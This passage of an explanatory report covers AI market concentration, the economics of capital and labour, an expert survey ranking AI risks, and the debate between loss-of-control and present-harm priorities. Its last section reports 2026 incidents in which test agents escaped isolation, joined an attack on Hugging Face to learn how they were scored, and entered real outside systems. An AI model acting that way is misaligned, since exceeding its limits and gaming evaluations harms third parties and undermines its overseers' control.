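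The real AI market may be close to this example. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The squares of those three shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12% can add at most 144. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the estimate is a year old. It also depends on how the market is defined. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were among the most used in June 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, according to 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*. Cheap models can lead in usage and still account for little of the spending. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Sacks has called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, a description that fits the spending figures better than the usage figures.

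The index can also miss dependence completely. Suppose ten companies sell software that drafts contracts, and each has 10% of the market. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, far below the threshold. But suppose eight of them send their customers' requests to the same AI model, while the other two each use a different one. Measured by model, the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the index is 6,600. If the supplier of the shared model withdraws it, 80% of customers lose their software on the same day. A law firm that had bought two of the ten products as a precaution could easily lose both. The eight products would also share the model's errors, just as employers who use the same screening system share its errors.

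The index also does not show which companies own stakes in others. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has put $5 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing service, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in*. The formula would count all three as independent competitors.

### The cost of switching

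A customer can be stuck with a supplier even in a market with many others. Suppose a company has 40 automated processes built on one model. Another model would do the work for $5,000 a month less, but an engineer paid $800 a day would need three days per process to rewrite and test the instructions. Switching would cost 40 × 3 × $800 = $96,000, which the savings would take more than 19 months to cover. Many managers would stay, and the current supplier could probably raise its prices somewhat before they switched.

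Companies can reduce this cost by testing their processes on several models from the start. EMARKETER advises marketers to treat AI platforms as interchangeable utilities. Many customers seem able to move at least part of their work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that some were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

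A second supplier helps most when the two are unlikely to fail together. If each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated technical reasons, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time. Political risks are not independent, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all under the US government's authority. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government first. A German manufacturer that used all three suppliers could still lose access to the best model from each because of a single US policy. Foreign customers therefore have more reason than American ones to want a supplier outside the United States, or a model that no supplier can switch off.

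### Downloadable models and falling prices

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Once customers have a copy on their own computers, no later order or change of strategy can remove it. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese makers of such models, rose on the first trading day after the June withdrawal, according to Digital Today. The head of Applied Compute, which helps companies build their own models, said it had received more interest in the past month than in the whole previous year. Applied Compute has a commercial reason to say this, but the rise in share prices also suggests growing interest in alternatives.

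Customers who don't want a Chinese model have other choices. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, The Next Web reported, and Amazon released a downloadable model called Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much.

Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose that Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo 10 cents, and that a person must fix every failure. If each repair costs $20, the average cost of a finished task is

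- $1 + 0.15 × $20 = $4.00 with Opus
- $0.10 + 0.35 × $20 = $7.10 with Ergo.

If a repair costs $2, Ergo is cheaper, averaging 80 cents against $1.30. The two cost the same when a repair costs $4.50. Downloadable models therefore limit suppliers' power more in simple work, where mistakes are cheap to fix, than in difficult work.

They also require hardware. Large 4 has a trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up about a terabyte of memory, more than 30 times what a good laptop has. Most companies would have to rent the machines, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so they would depend less on an AI developer and more on a cloud provider. Moving a model to another cloud is still easier than replacing one that has been withdrawn.

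The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But the price of the best model can still rise, as it did when Anthropic launched Fable at twice the price of Opus. A company that needs only what last year's best model could do will have more suppliers every year, but falling prices give much less protection to a company that must have the newest model, perhaps because its competitors do.

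### Income and influence for the owners

Owning part of a leading AI company has produced large paper gains, but such gains can shrink quickly. Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which quotes Amazon's accounts. Within two days of listing, Anthropic's shares had lost nearly all of their first-day rise, according to Fortune.

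The larger worry is that owners of capital could take a growing share of all income as AI replaces labour. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make this case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They argue that in the past, investors who bought more machines also needed people to work with them, which pushed wages up. If AI and robots can do everything a worker does, investors can put their profits into more AI and robots without hiring anybody, and income then goes to the people who already own the most.

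In a standard economic model, the result depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with capital such as machines and software:

owners' income ÷ workers' income = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here c is a constant that sets the starting point. Suppose that owners receive 40% of income and workers 60%, and that capital per worker then grows tenfold:

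| σ | Owners' share afterwards | Change in workers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace workers) | 6% | +144% |
| 1 | 40% | +151% |
| 2 (easy to replace workers) | 68% | +86% |

Even in the last row, workers nearly double their income, although their share of the total falls from 60% to 32%. Their income rises because the model only adds capital and doesn't let machines take over tasks that people used to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown that wages can fall when machines take over such tasks and the gain in productivity is small. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages could collapse if AI became able to do every task.

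Most estimates from past data put σ below 1, which would mean that more capital reduces the owners' share. This is weak reassurance, because the data cover machines that needed operators, while the argument is about AI that doesn't need them.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offer a better reply, which is that when automation makes some tasks very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the tasks that still need a person. If software becomes almost free but hospitals still need nurses, nurses' pay may become a larger part of the economy. Workers could keep a substantial share of income as long as some essential work can't be automated, or customers insist on having a person do it.

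William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. AI companies might keep more if they have few competitors and their customers can't easily leave, so the forms of concentration can reinforce each other. In the translation agency example, nothing required the owner to share the gains, but governments could tax owners' gains or give everyone a stake in the companies.

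Owners may use wealth to gain political influence, which would make such taxes harder to pass. The June withdrawal is ambiguous evidence of that influence. A call from Amazon led to the withdrawal of a competitor's best product, but Amazon was also one of the product's largest investors, and its motive remains unclear. Officials then overruled a company that FutureSearch expected to be worth about $1 trillion. The episode is stronger evidence of the government's power over AI companies than of their power over the government. The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It doesn't claim that this has happened.

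### The Bank of England's warning on borrowing

AI suppliers could also disrupt the economy by earning less than investors expect, even if they withdraw nothing. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls.

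Microsoft's arrangement with Anthropic is "circular" in that Microsoft invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic commits to buying computing from Microsoft. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer on similar terms, and borrows $20 billion to build data centres because the developer has promised to spend $30 billion there. If the developer's sales disappoint, the cloud company may lose both its investment and its customer, and it would still owe the $20 billion. Its lenders might include pension funds and insurers that never meant to invest in AI.

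This risk can arise even if the AI works exactly as its makers promised. It differs from the trading risk that the Bank described in 2025, in which similar models might all sell at once. Cheap downloadable models protect customers from depending on one supplier, but they could make the problem worse by cutting the profits that the borrowers need to repay their debts.

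## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Lost jobs, high rents and market crashes are hard to compare with each other, and even harder to compare with losing control of AI, which hasn't happened. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a single scale, which treats a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths. Assuming that governments and companies took sensible precautions, the experts thought a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment slightly more likely than one from AI that pursues its own goals, but the difference is too small to mean much.

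### Three rounds of questions

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts can then correct a misunderstanding or change their minds without deferring to whoever is most senior. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

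The team came from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group. It emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let people volunteer through a public form. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers could track replies to two of these channels, where 163 of the 826 people they invited (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results.

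For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause in the five years to September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so one expert may have pictured a reporting rule and another a strict licensing law.

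MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the points become a single severity score. It is an average of the five levels, weighted by the points. If an expert gives 10 points to level 1, 15 to level 2, 35 to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5, the score is

0.1 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.2.

The five highest-scoring risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or countries racing each other), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. They scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so they are practically tied. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm gets the same score, 3, as one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, so the probability of catastrophe is more useful for comparing extreme risks.

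### Catastrophe with and without mitigation

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the AI's own goals. "AI misalignment" means AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users, or against ethical standards. "Inequality and unemployment" includes declining job quality as well as job losses. The table gives the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030.

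| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
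| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | roughly 11–19% | 11% |

The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9% that remained and the 8-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The paper shows the figure for inequality only in a chart, but inequality is not among the largest falls it reports, which are 8 to 10 points, so the figure is probably between 11% and 19%.

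Without mitigation, power centralization is about one point above misalignment, environmental harm is level with misalignment, and inequality could be above or below it. With mitigation, power centralization and inequality are both two points above misalignment, and environmental harm is three points above. The experts apparently expect ordinary precautions to reduce the risk from misaligned AI more than the risk from concentrated power. One of them wrote that the organisations developing AI are "often best positioned to capture its benefits", which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

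The researchers mention two other possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Mitigation may already be under way for those risks, or they may have started higher and had more room to fall. Different starting levels can't explain the whole pattern, because misalignment, environmental harm and competitive dynamics all started at about 17% but fell by roughly 8, 5 and 10 points.

### How much the gaps mean

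The 95% interval for power centralization is almost 13 points wide and overlaps every other interval in the table. The paper's text gives intervals only for the five highest-scoring risks, and only under business as usual, but a rough calculation shows how little a two-point gap means. Suppose mitigation halves the width of the intervals. The average for power centralization would then be uncertain by about 3.2 points either way. If misalignment resembles dangerous capabilities, which had a similar number of raters, its average would be uncertain by about 2.4. The uncertainty in the difference between them would be

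√(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4 points either way.

A two-point gap is well within that margin. The calculation treats the two groups of raters as separate, although some experts probably rated both risks. The evidence that mitigation helps is much stronger, because each expert's two answers can be compared directly. The fall in expected severity was statistically significant for all 24 risks.

These intervals also account only for which experts happened to take part, not for whether experts of this kind tend to be right. Participants chose their own areas of expertise, so a different group rated each risk. Specialists in misalignment or inequality are likely to find their own subject more alarming than other people do, and nobody knows which group exaggerates more.

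An average can also hide deep disagreement. If 20 experts out of 100 put a risk at 50% and the other 80 put it at 1.25%, the average is 11%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization. On misalignment, one expert expected AI to be capable of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure by 2030, while another didn't think current tools could form their own goals.

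Loss of control is not one of the 24 categories, so the ranking does not show that it matters less than inequality. The sudden form falls partly under misalignment and partly under dangerous capabilities, which ranks above inequality. The gradual form belongs mostly under "loss of human agency", which covers people handing key decisions to AI. Adding these categories together would be wrong because they overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against it. But a risk split among several categories can look smaller than one with its own category.

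Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results are "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". The table supports that claim, but not a precise ranking of the risks.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. AI users and the public affected by AI typically scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, but the affected public scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

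This result partly follows from the definitions. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of the duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. Members of the public have little ability to act. A tenant can't change the software that recommends the rent, and an older person can't change the algorithm that sets a care budget. Airline passengers can't make their planes safer either, but mandatory standards and liability give airlines and aircraft makers strong reasons to protect them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI needs enforceable rules for the same reason. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

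Some experts objected to blaming developers for everything. One argued that the duty to protect call-centre workers falls on the employer who adopts a chatbot rather than on its maker, just as makers of solar panels don't have to look after coal miners. Another compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible but are not responsible for crime. The survey can't settle these disputes because participants gave one combined rating, and a regulator may have a duty to act on a harm it did nothing to cause. Developers also had little influence on the results, since only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company.

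### A million deaths or $100 billion

The scale covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, the environment, privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to rate it by the most severe one, according to MIT FutureTech. A risk that might cost $100 billion without killing anyone could therefore count as catastrophic, as could one that might kill more than a million people.

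These are very different amounts of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing one death is worth $10 million. The top three levels then compare as follows:

| Level | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Financial loss at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $10 million–$990 million | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | 100–1 million | $1 billion–$10 trillion | $100 million–$10 billion |
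| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $10 trillion | $100 billion or more |

At the bottom of the substantial and severe levels, the deaths are worth ten times the financial loss. The catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, but $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths, so the gap there is a hundredfold. It was a thousandfold until the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, partly because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. As a result of the change, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

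A low financial threshold can raise economic risks in the ranking. Suppose inequality has an 11% chance of costing at least $100 billion, but only a 1% chance of costing $10 trillion. Suppose also that misalignment has a 9% chance of catastrophe, including a 5% chance of more than a million deaths. Inequality ranks higher on the study's scale, at 11% to 9%. If the financial threshold were $10 trillion, inequality would score 1% and misalignment at least 5%.

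One panel member showed that an economic risk could easily reach the threshold. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each spend a year out of work, they lose $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic even if society as a whole is flourishing. The same problem occurred on a small scale at the translation agency, where six people lost income while the total grew. It isn't clear whether experts were meant to subtract the winners' gains from the losses.

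The mismatch probably affected the results less than it could have. A loss of $100 billion over five years is well under a tenth of 1% of what the world's workers earn in that time. Experts who applied the number literally to lost wages should have considered a catastrophe from unemployment quite likely, yet the panel's average estimate was far below 50%. Many may instead have followed the scale's wording, which describes this level of financial loss as "economic collapse". Others may have misremembered the number, since comments on scams and cyberattacks refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion.

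The scale also distorts the comparison in other ways. Misaligned AI could do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so the low threshold raises its probability too. Human extinction counts the same as a million deaths, which understates misalignment if extinction is a real possibility. Permanent authoritarian rule also counts the same as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest it might be closer to 100 million, so the scale may understate power centralization as well. They acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and propose another Delphi study to agree on better ones. Asking for separate probabilities of deaths and financial losses would help, because each expert gave only one set of points per risk, which doesn't show which kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

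It is also unclear how much of the harm experts attributed to AI. In some comments, they count all the harm from misinformation during the pandemic, or from the war in Ukraine. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all causes and not just AI. If they would hardly change, the experts may have estimated the chance of a disaster involving AI, rather than how much AI increases the chance of a disaster.

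### Forecasting tournaments

Other groups have given much lower probabilities for much worse events. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Saeri and colleagues report that tournaments defining a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The panel's 17% for misalignment is about 50 times the top of that range.

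Much of that gap must come from the definitions. The tournaments' threshold required 800 times as many deaths, and a large financial loss did not count. Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) do. The specialists may still be right, because they may know things about AI that general forecasters don't, and a good record of predicting elections or wars may not carry over to a new technology. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask both groups for the probability that AI causes at least a million deaths by 2030.

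Saeri and colleagues also say that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which is a loose test because 2% and 20% would pass it. The question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. If each life is valued at $10 million, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to $10 billion, so the financial threshold is 20 times higher than the one for deaths. On the Delphi scale, by the same valuation, the financial threshold is lower than the one for deaths.

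### Cost, neglect and reversibility

A government deciding how to spend money on AI risks would need to know how much the money would reduce each risk, as well as the risk's probability and severity. ISO 31000, a common standard for risk management, advises putting effort into risks in proportion to the expected harm. But suppose $100 million would reduce one risk from 12% to 11.9% and another from 9% to 8%. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, the money would do ten times as much good on the second risk. The panel's mitigation scenario gives some indication of which risks respond to effort, but it doesn't include costs, and the researchers did not ask which measures would work.

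The next $100 million also does less good where others have already paid for the most useful work. If a thousand researchers study one risk and ten study another, an eleventh person on the second may achieve more than another thousand on the first. The ranking doesn't show how much work is already being done on each risk. According to MIT Sloan, MIT FutureTech plans to examine whether AI developers and large companies are responding in proportion to the experts' concern. This would help identify neglected risks.

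The scale mostly does not account for how long a harm lasts, except in a few areas such as the environment. A financial crash that cost $100 billion and ended within a year would get the same score as a permanent dictatorship. Governments can often reverse part of an economic loss, as Australia did when it refunded the Robodebt victims, though no refund could undo the suicides. People who lost control of AI might be unable to regain it. How much extra weight a permanent loss deserves is partly a moral question.

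The five-year limit leaves out more. It excludes an AI that escapes human control in 2032, and most of the damage from a slow shift of income towards the owners of AI, even if that shift began before 2030 and continued for the rest of the century.

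## The dispute over which risks should come first

Two people could accept every figure in the expert survey and still disagree about what to work on first. One might give priority to irreversible harms, and the other to harms that people are suffering now. A third might reject this choice, because people could lose control of AI through the same changes that are already taking away their work and influence. Governments and foundations act on one or another of these views whenever they decide what to regulate or fund.

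### The case for putting loss of control first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Leading AI scientists signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They wanted the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say that it should come before unemployment or unfair decisions. People who do hold that view argue roughly as follows:

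1. Companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people at most tasks, and they may succeed.
2. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and nobody can yet reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction, and it might be capable enough to succeed.
4. People who lost control of such a system might never regain it.
5. The precautions must therefore come first, because nobody could add them afterwards.

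Philosophers call the first half of step 2 the orthogonality thesis, as Kasirzadeh explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Step 4 matters most to the argument because it separates loss of control from harms that governments can at least partly reverse.

The risk also deserves attention even if its probability is low, because the stakes are so large. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even a chance of one in 10,000 amounts to 800,000, not counting future generations. *Big bang, low bar* makes the general point in its title: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The paper, published in 2024, was a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

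Stix and colleagues offer a later defence that doesn't depend on AI having bad goals. They argue that companies and governments have strong reasons to give capable systems more and more access to money, computers and infrastructure. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a serious enough failure could lead to loss of control. An ordinary malfunction might be enough, even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, though they don't estimate when it might come or how likely any particular disaster is.

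Critics mostly dispute the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has past cases or fixed rules from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

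The asteroid example weakens the case for giving speculative risks a low priority. YR4's true chance of impact might have been zero, but astronomers still took more measurements, and much of what AI safety researchers ask for is the equivalent of that. However, telescopes can follow an asteroid for years, whereas a deceptive AI system might look safe until it was too late to respond. Uncertainty about the risk therefore does little to weaken the case for substantial spending on loss of control now, though it does much more to weaken the case for spending nearly all the money there, which depends on numbers nobody has.

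### The case for putting present harms first

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take the opposite view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that forecasts of superintelligence get too much attention and money while systems already in use harm people who have little power to object.

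Loi and colleagues also object to one way of comparing harms. Multiplying even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a result larger than any harm to people alive today. They think this method is biased towards whatever is easy to count and has no good way to represent a person's right to be treated lawfully. For example, the Australian government had to return the money it took through Robodebt because it had no right to take it, and it would have had to do so even if spending the same sum on AI safety research could have prevented more harm.

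They also argue that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies. Almost everyone opposes it, so working to prevent it looks politically neutral, and a company can fund research on it without changing its products. Questions about who should be liable for a wrongful rejection, or whether a town has enough water for a data centre, threaten profits much sooner.

Rejecting "longtermist" arithmetic doesn't refute the expected-value case for putting loss of control first, because that case doesn't need trillions of future people, as the calculation with eight billion shows. The argument about rights is stronger, because a government can have a duty to stop its own unlawful conduct however large the other dangers are, though that duty doesn't determine how it should spend the rest of its budget.

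Narayanan and Kapoor set a similar priority for different reasons. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. If so, inequality, concentrated power, job losses and damage to democracy matter more than an AI takeover. They also argue that a system that took instructions dangerously literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

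The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to detect sepsis, when the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having chosen it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly answered this by noting that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Doctors who ask ChatGPT for a second opinion also still make the decision themselves.

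Those figures are now old, and present harms provide some of the best evidence against the idea that organisations demand proof before relying on a system. Australian officials relied on both Robodebt and the home-care algorithm without good evidence that the results were accurate. Neither system was powerful enough to escape human control, but officials who trusted them with important decisions may not be much more careful with more powerful systems.

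### Experiments on distraction

Researchers can test part of the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

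Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
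| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 (not significant) |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, and it is less than 5% of the scale's range. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the researchers adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

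The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. But participants read five headlines once, and they could rate both kinds of harm highly. A parliament has limited sitting days, so time spent on one bill is unavailable for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

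*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than warnings about extinction did. This suggests that campaigners against loss of control have their own reasons to talk about present harms.

### Money and laws

Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also point out that its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but not that another group lost money or influence as a result, because Open Philanthropy might never have paid for audits of welfare software otherwise. In November 2023, soon after the extinction warnings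 drew so much attention, ten other American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on people's rights, jobs and democracy.

One sum is a total of past grants and the other is a pledge, so the gap between them means little. Both are tiny next to spending on AI itself. The largest cloud companies were expected to borrow about 900 times the $336 million in 2026 alone. If either camp is short of money, competition from the other explains little of the shortage.

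It is also hard to show what caused the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument step by step, including the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid progress then worried people.

At first glance, the European Union seems to have let catastrophic risks crowd out economic and social harms. Its AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to benefits, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission can evaluate these models,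 restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice for these models doesn't count lost jobs or unfair hiring as systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four that it does include: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

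Opposition from industry explains the setbacks to the other rules better than competition from people worried about superintelligence. The order of these events doesn't show that fear of extinction delayed those rules. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and businesses had been pressing for lighter rules. In the United States, too, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one and still faced a legal challenge from xAI, an AI company.

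A legislature can address both kinds of risk, as California did in autumn 2025. Within a few weeks, it enacted the law on common pricing algorithms and Senate Bill 53, which requires leading developers to report "critical safety incidents," including loss of control. In Washington, neither camp has achieved much. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Congress and federal agencies had taken no concrete action by May 2026 even on ideas that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

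The British prime minister's position gives some support to the distraction argument. Business Quarter reported that in November 2026 the prime minister called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill. That order would delay any protection the bill might give workers or benefit claimants.

### The test-environment breakouts of 2026

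In July 2026, during a security test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents that were supposed to be isolated joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

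These incidents are hard to classify as either near-term or long-term. They had real victims, and the remedies so far are familiar. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Yet the behaviour resembled what people fear from loss of control, because the agents, in pursuing a goal, went past limits their makers had set. In terms of the four dimensions Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed, the capabilities were current, the harm was certain and the damage was limited. The incidents matter mostly for what they suggest about systems that would be much harder to stop.

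The companies stopped the agents, so these incidents don't show that people had lost control in the strong sense. They fall near the mild end of the scale that Stix and colleagues use. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

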